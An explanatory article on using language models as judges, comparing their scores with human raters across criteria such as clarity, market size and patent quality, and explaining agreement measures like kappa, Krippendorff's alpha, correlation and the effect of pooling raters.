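# How well language models reproduce human judgements across different evaluation criteria

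## What does it mean to reproduce a human judgement?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to a written prompt. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used such models to grade text as well as to write it. A developer might use a third model to judge which of two chatbot versions answered better, and a firm might use a model to pick which of its three hundred product ideas are worth a meeting. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is attractive largely because careful human evaluation is slow and expensive. Whether a model's scores can replace human ones has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the quality being judged. A model could agree closely with people on whether a summary reads smoothly but hardly at all on whether a product has a market.

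### Judges, raters and rubrics

A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares things by a stated standard, and a *rater* is a person who does the same. Each thing they score is an *item*, such as a summary, an essay or a business plan. A *criterion* is one quality of the item, such as fluency or market size (many papers say "dimension"), and a *rubric* is the written instruction that defines what each score on that criterion means. The *panel* is the group of raters whose scores are compared with the judge's. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function J(x, c) = y, which takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict y from an ordered scale. Because the verdict depends on the criterion as well as the item, the same model reading the same text under a new criterion is, for measurement purposes, a new instrument.

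Business ideas make a convenient example, because the criteria for judging them are so unlike one another. Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*, describe a competition in which programs read a patent and proposed a product that a company could launch within three years. From this work came a larger dataset, for which Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,100 expert scores on some 300 ideas. One of the ideas takes a patented method for customising user interfaces and applies it to electronic medical records, where each member of staff has permissions that depend on their role. To have a judge score an idea like this one for innovativeness, the researchers send a prompt with these parts:

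1. a statement of the task, which is to evaluate a product idea that draws on a patent;
2. the instruction for the criterion, with a scale that runs from 1 (a well-known application) to 5 (potentially groundbreaking);
3. in some versions, examples of other patents and ideas with the scores that experts gave them;
4. the patent and the idea to score;
5. the form of the answer: a score, a brief reason, and a confidence between 0 and 100.

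The reply is a single line. For example, one judge gave the medical-records idea a 2, explaining that this is a known use in healthcare IT, although few have explored the specific application to changing clinical workflows. The researchers discarded every prediction with a confidence below 80, but this removed fewer than one in three hundred predictions on any criterion.

### Four kinds of criteria

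A reader can tell from the text whether the medical-records idea is clearly described. The guidelines for the 2025 competition give a low clarity score to "a platform contributing to carbon neutrality", because readers can't picture the product, and the top score to a washing machine that responds to voice commands. A reader can see the difference without knowing anything about the washing-machine industry.

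How many companies would buy a product depends on market facts that can't be established from its description. For a hospital product, these include how many hospitals exist, what they already use and what they can afford. A rater has to know such facts or look them up to place a product on the competition's scale for business products, which has a service for quick prototypes of car parts at the bottom and procurement software at the top. The organisers let raters consult a search engine or ChatGPT, so a language model may have influenced some of the "human" scores.

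A rater can only forecast whether something will work within three years, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

One criterion is whether a product serves an important need. The guidelines for consumer products rank tangled earphone cables at the low end, shoulder pain from computer work in the middle, and the risk of falls among elderly people at home at the top. Most people would accept that order, but two raters who agreed on all the facts about falls and shoulder pain could still disagree about which problem deserves a company's effort, because they weigh severity against the number of people affected differently.

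It is hard to separate criteria that depend on the text from those that depend on outside knowledge, uncertain outcomes or values. In the 2025 competition, technical validity means feasibility within three years, which is a forecast. Yet its score levels depend on whether the patented technology would support a prototype or a production-ready version, which an engineer might be able to judge today. The consumer scale for need measures severity and importance, while the business scale measures the returns a company could expect, which is largely a question about money.

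Criteria for research proposals mix different kinds of judgement in the same way. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), a paper on automated research ideation, gives judges and raters the same rubric. Its groundedness criterion requires every core claim to trace to a named paper or result. A reader can see from the proposal whether a claim names a source, but has to check the source to know whether it supports the claim. Judging novelty requires knowledge of the field, and judging expected effectiveness means predicting whether the idea would beat existing methods. Significance covers both whether the idea is important and whether others are likely to build on it, so one score combines a value judgement with a prediction.

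The four kinds are therefore a hypothesis to test. If it holds, model judges should agree with people most where the text contains the answer, and less as a criterion depends more on outside knowledge, the future or values. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, but counts market size among the criteria that a reader can judge mainly from the proposal. Market size could also be classed as outside knowledge, so criteria should be sorted before the results are in. Brevity is hard to classify too, because anyone can count the words in a text, but how many are too many depends on the reader. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of 24 machine-written explanations of software failures, judges and people agreed well on the criteria about causes and remedies and less well on whether the explanation was brief.

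### Three targets

Reproducing a human judgement can mean matching one rater's score, r(x, c); matching a panel's mean or median score, m(x, c); or giving the correct score, y*(x, c), where one exists, which a competent person ought to give. A model can match any one of these without matching the other two.

The medical-records idea shows how the first two can differ. One expert gave it a 2 for innovativeness. A judge whose prompt contained that expert's earlier scores also gave it a 2. A judge whose prompt contained other experts' scores gave it a 4 and described it as a plausible but not obvious extension of the patent. Hirota and colleagues point out that the two judges described the idea in much the same way but differed over how much novelty deserves a high mark. The second judge missed this expert's score by two points on a five-point scale. It might represent the panel better, but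 a single example cannot establish that, and Hirota and colleagues warn that a pooled standard may be one that no individual holds.

Matching one person's judgements also requires those judgements to stay the same over time. Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged. Another 37.5% went up by a point and 25% went down by a point. These percentages could have come from as few as eight scores, so the exact rate is uncertain. But if an expert's scores change even modestly, a judge that reproduced the old scores perfectly would disagree with some of the scores the same expert would give today.

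Most studies instead test whether a model can reproduce the judgement of a panel. They merge several ratings of each item into one *reference score*, which many papers call a gold label, and treat close agreement with it as the sign of a good judge. Merging can produce a score that no rater gave. The ratings 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, for example, have a median of 2 but a mean of 3. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many items may have no gold label at all, either because the criterion is ambiguous or because the raters disagree on principle. The choice of target can affect which system is selected. In the paper's experiments, existing ways of validating judges sometimes selected a system that performed as much as 34% worse than the one an alternative method would have picked.

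Whether a judgement can be checked against the truth depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues study whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They treat the correct verdict as a fact about the claim and the evidence, regardless of what annotators think, but admit that in practice annotators are needed to establish it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, reserve the word "subjectivity" for judgements that have no unique objective answer, such as whether a reply is interesting or suitably cautious. They add that disagreement alone does not make a question subjective, since people also disagree about plain facts. The size of a market is a fact even if nobody on the panel knows it, and whether a product works within three years will be a fact by then, but no such measurement can settle how much a need matters.

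Suppose every expert on a panel calls the market for the medical-records product a niche, and the judge does too. If most hospitals have bought the product a few years later, the judge reproduced the panel's judgement perfectly, including its mistake. A judge that predicted a large market would have been right, but it would have failed every test of agreement with people. The experts' unanimity would not have helped, because raters can all agree and still be wrong.

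### The first results, in 2023

Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a machine's text shares with a human-written one, and they match human opinion only loosely. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a replacement. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the definition of a single criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, and had the model write a list of evaluation steps. It then added those steps to the prompt with the article and the summary, and GPT-4 returned a score from 1 to 5.

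Models tend to score in whole numbers and to repeat the same one, often 3. To get finer scores, Liu and colleagues multiplied each possible score by the probability that the model would give it, then added up the results. They could not get these probabilities from GPT-4, so they sampled twenty answers and used the frequencies instead. For example, twelve 3s and eight 4s give a score of 3.4.

The paper reports a rank correlation with human scores for each criterion, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For summaries, the correlations were 0.58 for coherence, 0.55 for relevance, and 0.51 for both fluency and factual consistency with the article. (The paper's headline average is 0.514, but the four printed values average 0.536.) For replies in a conversation, the highest was 0.63, for how engaging the reply was, and the lowest was 0.55, for how well it was grounded in its source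 material. The four kinds would suggest the opposite order if engagement is a matter of taste and grounding a matter of text, although the gap is small.

In June 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and gave them to six chatbots. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, chose the better answer from each pair they saw. GPT-4 did the same, judging each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever answer comes first. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The abstract reports this as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans.

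That 85% excludes all ties, and the researchers also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers were put in a different order. This excludes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the raters. With them included, GPT-4 agrees with raters 66% of the time, compared with 63% between raters and 33% for random voting. GPT-4 still does about as well as another person, but the level of agreement is much lower. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

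### What an overall figure leaves out

Zheng and colleagues noted the main limitation of their own study, which is that the components of helpfulness, including accuracy, relevance and creativity, are "all combined into a single metric". A vote for the better answer therefore reflects several judgements and how much weight the voter gave each one.

Cao and colleagues separate the differences a judge sees between two answers from the weight the judge gives them. In their model, d records which answer has more of each quality, and w gives the weight of each quality. They approximate the probability that a judge prefers the first answer as σ(b + w·d), where b is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Two judges with the same d but different w can therefore agree on how the answers differ and still prefer different ones. This happened with a pair of home-workout plans, on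 which 19 judges split 8 to 11. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful.

People also agree more often on individual criteria than on which answer is better overall: in 21 disputed cases, seven raters agreed 92.8% of the time on the former and 57.6% on the overall winner. The low overall figure is expected, because the researchers chose cases on which models disagreed. The comparisons also covered only two or three criteria per case. Even so, the gap shows that overall agreement can be low when agreement on individual criteria is high. A judge and a rater can also choose the same winner for different reasons.

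A simpler problem with averaging agreement over criteria is that the result depends on how many scores each criterion contributes. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of clarity scores and 50% of importance scores has an overall agreement of 82% if four fifths of the scores concern clarity and the rest importance, but 58% if only one fifth concern clarity. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found such differences between criteria. Judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria, with the same items, judges and raters throughout.

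High agreement may also come from measuring the wrong quality. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This does not show that GPT-4 relied on surface cues in 2023. But a judge could have done so and still matched people on a good share of the votes, so agreement alone cannot show which quality the judge was measuring.

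Many later studies therefore ask for one verdict per criterion. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, a judge decides whether a response satisfies each item on a list of requirements. Individual verdicts agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, and the two reviewers agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. *MBA* (2026) likewise uses a single fixed model to score machine-written business ideas separately on each of the patent competition's six criteria. How well the model judges clarity is no evidence of how well it judges market size. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues more generally that a scorer validated for one target may not be valid for another, and that validity depends on the particular use of a score.

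## How is agreement measured on one criterion?

Suppose a judge and a rater have each marked the same 100 product descriptions as clear or unclear. The obvious way to compare them is to calculate the share of descriptions they marked the same. Researchers call this exact match, raw agreement or percent agreement. On scales with more than two points, they often also report the share of items on which the two scores differ by at most one point.

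Exact match includes agreement that occurs by chance, and chance agreement is highest when nearly every item gets the same mark. Suppose the judge and the rater both pass 82 of 100 descriptions and both fail 2. The judge also passes 8 that the rater fails, and fails 8 that the rater passes. They agree on 84% of the descriptions, and each passes 90. If both had assigned their 90 passes at random, they would have agreed on a pass 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on a fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. Their actual agreement is only two percentage points higher.

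### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa expresses this gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the rater each use each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For the product descriptions, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common convention in which a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial".

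Kappa can differ widely even when exact match is nearly the same. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people checked a judge's verdicts on whether a response broke a given rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, only slightly more than in the example, but kappa was 0.71. This implies chance agreement of only about 54%, because the verdicts were split much more evenly between yes and no than in the example.

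Scott's pi uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the two scorers' pooled frequencies. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared it with percent agreement on a task where people rarely disagree. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges (eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules) marked the answers correct or incorrect against a reference list. Human markers matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96.

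Percent agreement was high for nearly all the judges and barely distinguished them, whereas pi showed clear differences. One small model, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people more than 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59, while the best judges reached about 0.88. This matters because people who run such tests mostly want the total score. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave a model a total more than 10 points away from the human total. When pi was above 0.80, the gap was at most about 5 points.

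Plain kappa and pi treat any two different scores as complete disagreement, however close they are, which is too strict for a five-point scale. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its size, usually the difference between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). It then divides the total by the total expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of machine-written extracts from Italian tax rulings, had two tax-law experts score 28 extracts. On whether the legal issue was stated at the right level of generality, they gave the same score 64% of the time and were within a point 93% of the time. Kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic weights, which give small disagreements relatively less weight.

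Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two scores in the dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, it can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats scores from 1 to 5 as evenly spaced, for which the usual distance is the squared difference. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha to kappa because alpha allows any number of raters and handles missing scores. With one judge, one rater and no missing scores, the choice between alpha and kappa hardly matters. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both for 21 judges on three benchmarks, and the two never differed by much more than 0.03.

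### When almost every item passes

Correcting for chance can produce a low score even when two raters mostly agree. The two tax-law experts also scored how well each summary was written. They gave the same score to 22 of the 28 summaries and were never more than a point apart, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance. The published averages imply that one expert gave 24 fives and four fours, the other gave 26 fives and two fours, and no summary got a four from both. With those scores, the experts would be expected to agree on 80.6% of summaries by chance, but they actually agreed on 78.6%.

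Nearly all the summaries were good, so the data hardly tested whether these experts could recognise a bad one, and it would be odd to conclude that they disagree about good writing. *From Judgments to Issues* relies instead on Gwet's AC2, which is designed to stay stable when most items get the same score, and reports a value of 0.98. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason, since its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement with two substitutes for kappa. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels, while Gwet's AC1 assumes that chance agreement becomes rarer as the labels become more lopsided.

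For the 100 product descriptions, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80, against a kappa of 0.11. The higher figures are not obviously fairer, because a judge that passed every description without reading it would beat the original judge on exact match (90%), PABAK (0.80) and AC1 (0.89). Its kappa would be 0. Kappa is therefore the better measure here if the judge is meant to catch unclear descriptions. The plain count is also useful, and it shows that the original judge caught 2 of the 10 descriptions that the rater failed.

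Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the human labels are the same. Norman and colleagues point out that the standard way of loading RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, puts the better answer first every time, so the human label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals the share of pairs on which the judge picks "A", which is also the observed agreement, so every judge gets a kappa of 0, however accurate it is. When the researchers shuffled the order, the same benchmark gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90. Safety tests have a milder form of the problem, since almost every answer to a question such as "did the model refuse?" may be no. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. When one label dominates, a low kappa may mean a poor judge or too few hard cases, and readers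 need the underlying counts to tell which.

### Correlation and score offset

A firm that wants to pick its ten best ideas may not care whether the judge's scores equal the rater's, as long as the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation is calculated the same way after replacing each score with its rank.

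Suppose a rater gives four ideas 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both correlations are 1, and exact match is 0. The judge always scores one point lower than the rater, a consistent difference called a *score offset*. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so correlations can't reveal an offset. Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that scores about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. They also tested 54 real judges on whether an answer matched a reference answer. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

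A judge with an offset can still rank models correctly. In the trivia experiment, a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer had a pi of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99). Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher, whose marks are all too low but still put the students in the right order.

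The intraclass correlation, or ICC, takes offsets into account. It compares the variation among items with the total variation, which includes any difference between the scorers' averages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this version for n items and k scorers:

ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n)

I measures the variation among the items' average scores, R measures the variation among the raters' average scores, and E measures the remaining variation. For the four ideas, I is 3.33, R is 2 and E is 0, which gives 0.77. A related formula gives the reliability of an average over several raters, which matters when a study pools their scores into one reference score.

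Applied to the two examples, the measures give these results:

| Measure | 100 descriptions, pass or fail | Four ideas, one point apart | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.84 | 0 | Luck, and the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | −0.23 | The size of a miss |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.11 | 0.71 | Whether misses come from an offset or from scatter |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.12 | 0.71 | Whether misses come from an offset or from scatter |
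| Pearson correlation | 0.11 | 1 | Any offset, and any stretching of the scale |
| Rank correlation | 0.11 | 1 | Any offset, and how far apart the scores are |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.11 | 0.77 | Whether misses come from an offset or from scatter |

The values are above 0.7, even though the judge never gave the right score, because the four ideas' scores span most of the scale and a one-point offset is small compared with that spread.

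No single measure suits every purpose, and some studies now report several. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses rank correlation because its purpose is to rank systems. It also uses mean absolute error (the average gap between the judge's score and the human score) because a uniformly strict judge can still have a high correlation. It adds kappa for the pass mark, the most important cut-off in German grading. Other studies report only one or two measures, which makes them hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, could plot 13 studies by raw agreement but only 10 by kappa. However, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns for Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha, although none of them explained why judges and people disagreed.

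### A patent attorney's scores and a judge's

The measures can give equally different results on real scores. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had AI systems draft patent applications from scientific reports. A separate model scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the researchers averaged its scores over five runs. A professional patent attorney scored some of the drafts on the same criteria, which gave 22 matched pairs of scores.

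| Criterion | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Score offset (judge minus attorney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | 0.693 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.624 | 0.527 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.207 | 0.119 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.042 | 0.082 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
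| Overall (mean of the five) | 0.717 | 0.513 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

Disclosure strength measures whether the application describes the invention fully enough to support what it claims. The judge tracked the attorney's scores fairly well but scored drafts 3.41 points higher on average. Its mean absolute error equals this offset, so it almost never scored a draft below the attorney. A draft the attorney scored 4 would therefore get roughly a 7 from the judge, and in the judge's rubric a 4 means significant deficiencies while a 7 means generally solid. A firm could use this judge to choose the better-disclosed of two drafts, but it would be unwise to let the judge decide when a draft is ready to file.

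The pattern for claim strength is the reverse. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. The judge's scores for them differed from the attorney's by only a third of a point on average, with almost no offset, but the correlation was close to zero. Probably both gave most drafts nearly the same score. If so, a judge that gave every draft the same score could also have had a small error, even though it could not tell strong claims from weak ones.

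The overall correlation of 0.717 is higher than that for four of the five criteria. Averaging the scores gives the most influence to the criteria on which drafts differ most. A reader who saw only the overall figure might well trust the judge to compare claims, but the study provides no evidence that it can.

The order of the criteria is weak evidence that judges do best where the answer is visible in the draft. Anyone can see whether a figure is legible, whereas prosecution resilience depends on earlier inventions and on what a patent examiner will object to. The evidence is weak partly because there was only one attorney, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. With only 22 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals also overlap, running from about −0.33 to 0.50 for claim strength and from about 0.27 to 0.83 for disclosure strength. The true uncertainty is larger, because the drafts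 came from only ten reports and drafts of the same invention are not independent.

### What distorts comparisons between criteria

Even with plenty of data, scoring one criterion on a shorter scale than another can make it look easier to judge. Two scorers who pick at random, with every score equally likely, agree 50% of the time on a two-point scale, 20% on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale. If a 3 or above counts as a pass, the judge and the rater agree on three of the four ideas that the judge scored one point too low, so exact match rises from 0 to 75% even though the original scores haven't changed. Errors measured in points also depend on the scale, since one point is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5 but a ninth of the range from 1 to 10. Dividing the mean error by the range puts both scales in the same units, but it doesn't show whether people and models use a long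 scale differently from a short one.

Li and colleagues tested how the rating scale affects agreement between people and language models. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and open-ended instructions. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items on three scales, from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students waited about a week or more between scales. The researchers compared the students' average scores with the models' average scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Mean error as a share of the scale's range was also lowest on 0–5 and highest on 0–10.

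This modestly supports scoring from 0 to 5. The advantage over 0–100 is only 0.013, and agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for open-ended instructions. The result also doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because everyone could use fractions on every scale. The scale changed for the students as well as the models, and the students agreed with each other slightly more on 0–5, so some of the gain may have come from them.

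There is firmer evidence that a model's scores for an item can depend on the scale, even after rescaling. If a longer scale only stretched the scores, a model's rescaled scores would agree almost perfectly from one scale to another. They nearly did for moral choices, with an average ICC of 0.958 across the three scales. For open-ended instructions, the average was 0.740, and the weakest model's was 0.479. If a study scores clarity out of 5 and originality out of 100, a difference in agreement may therefore come from the scales rather than the criteria.

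Bunched scores distort comparisons in a similar way. On the 0–5 scale, open-ended instructions had the smallest error of the six benchmarks (8.5% of the range) but also the lowest ICC (0.517), the same combination of small errors and poor discrimination seen with the patent claims. Mixing different kinds of item raises the ICC instead. The pooled ICC was 0.853, while the six separate figures average 0.72. Much of the pooled agreement comes from differences between tasks, which a judge can reproduce without being able to rank the items within each task.

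Small samples make these problems worse, particularly for kappa on a lopsided criterion. Suppose the judge changed two of its verdicts on the 100 product descriptions, failing one more that the rater failed and passing one more that the rater passed. Exact match would rise from 84% to 86%, but kappa would double from 0.11 to 0.22, so a ranking of criteria by kappa can depend on a handful of items.

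### Scoring or choosing

A study can avoid offsets by asking which of two items is better on the criterion. The judge that scored four ideas one point too low would choose the same winner as the rater in all six possible pairs. Models may also be better at comparing items than at scoring them one by one. Thakur and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for texts, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which models that also read images matched people in pairwise choices but diverged substantially from them in scores.

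Choosing between two items loses information that some decisions need. The better of two ideas may still be bad, and the choice doesn't show how far apart they are. Because 300 ideas make 44,850 pairs, researchers compare only a sample. A sample with many very unequal pairs makes the judge look better than it is, as GPT-4's results on MT-Bench suggest. Unlike separate scores, choices can also form a loop. Li and colleagues cite studies in which judges preferred a first item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so the items couldn't be ranked.

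The order in which the two answers are shown is a further source of error. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, the small model Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of pairs in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench, whose pairs differ in objective correctness. The same model was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the pairs again in the same order, so repeating the test without swapping the answers would not have exposed the problem. Newer and larger models are generally less sensitive to order, but not uniformly so. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of pairs in MT-Bench and 2% in JudgeBench, while GPT-5.4 did so on 11.4% and 10.5%.

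Measured agreement depends on how researchers count ties. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human votes 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and all 21 judges showed a similar gap. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but correcting for that would only lower 84.9% to a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably explain the rest, because the exact-match figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all three verdicts, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. Instructions can also change how many ties a judge gives. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found that a judge can move towards abstaining when its prompt tells it very firmly to disregard presentation. Such a judge may agree with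 people more often on the pairs it does decide only because it abstains on the difficult ones.

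## Which human standard should a model be held to?

A correlation of 0.70 between a model's scores and a person's can be excellent or poor, depending on how closely people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 machine-written responses, and the correlation between any two people's ratings averaged 0.967. A model at 0.70 would fall far short. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, the correlation between two people's scores was only about 0.71, so a model at 0.70 would agree with a person about as well as another person does.

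The *human baseline* for a criterion is how closely one rater agrees with the others on the same items. A model judge can easily be compared with this baseline when both figures measure agreement between two scorers. In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.76, slightly above the judge's 0.71. The comparison is misleading when the judge is compared with the average of a whole panel but each rater is compared with only one other rater.

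### How pooling flatters a judge

A rater's score reflects the quality of the item, but also the rater's own tastes and lapses. Averaging several raters cancels some of these out, so the average is easier to predict than any one rater. If two raters correlate r on average, then:

corr(judge, mean of k raters) = corr(judge, one rater) × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If each rater's scores are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the mean of k raters has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is less than 1 unless the raters agree perfectly. The judge's covariance with that mean equals its average covariance with a single rater. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the mean's smaller standard deviation makes the judge's correlation with it higher than its average correlation with a single rater.

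*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which tested judges on Indian languages, supplies realistic figures. On task quality, judges correlated 0.418 with one rater, and two raters correlated 0.474. With three raters the multiplier is 1.24, which lifts the judge's correlation to 0.519. This is above the human figure of 0.474, although the judge has not changed. The fair comparison is with another person who faces the same panel mean:

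| Raters in the panel | Judge with the panel mean | Another person with the panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.588 |
| 9 | 0.573 | 0.650 |
| No limit | 0.607 | 0.688 |

The judge falls short by the same proportion in every row. A careless comparison can also favour people. For example, correlating a rater's scores with a three-person mean that includes those scores gives 0.81, which is inflated because the scores are partly being correlated with themselves.

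Unmatched comparisons are easy to find. *M-GATE* reports that the mean of three model judges correlated 0.78 with the mean of three people, "at least as high as" the 0.71 between two people. But one judge correlated about 0.65 with one person, and averaging on both sides should raise that to about 0.77, close to the reported 0.78. By the same arithmetic, the matched human standard, the correlation between the means of two separate groups of three people, would be about 0.88.

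*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model judge with the mean of 16 experts and concludes that the judge matches expert opinion more consistently than one expert matches another. Suppose each pair of experts correlates at 0.40. Using the mean of all 16 would multiply the judge's correlation by about 1.5, so a judge that correlated at only 0.30 with each expert would reach 0.45 and appear to outperform them. The panel's mean may still be the right standard, but showing that the judge does better than a person requires comparing the person with that mean too.

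### Giving a person the same test

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this *matched comparison* to three earlier studies of judges in software engineering. They took the scores of the judge that each study had reported as its best:

- GPT-4-turbo had scored 1,163 short summaries of Java or Python code. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
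- GPT-4 had scored 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 for how well it captured what changed and how well it explained why.
- Mistral Large had scored the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, each rated by nine computer science students.

The researchers held out each rater in turn and measured that rater's agreement with the median of the others, then measured the judge's agreement with the median of the full panel. With three raters, the held-out rater is compared with the median of only two, which removes little noise. The researchers therefore also treated the judge as an extra rater and compared it with people one at a time. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha over all the items.

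| Criterion | Judge with panel median | Rater with median of the others | Judge with one rater | One rater with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
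| Fluency, Python | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| What changed | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Why it changed | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The judge looks better than people on why the code changed (0.75 against 0.69) and readability (0.28 against 0.18) when its agreement with the panel is compared with one rater's agreement with another. In the matched comparison, the judge is behind on all nine rows, although the gaps for readability and for why the code changed (0.03) could be sampling error. However, GPT-4's lower agreement with individual raters on why the code changed is statistically clear.

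The commit message results seem to count against the idea that judges do best when the text contains the answer. A reader can check a description of what changed against the code, but the code may not show why it changed. Yet GPT-4 came much closer to human ratings on the "why" criterion than on the "what" criterion, with the same messages and raters. One explanation is that raters checked whether a message gave a reason, which they could see in the message itself, and not whether the reason was true.

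### Disputed items

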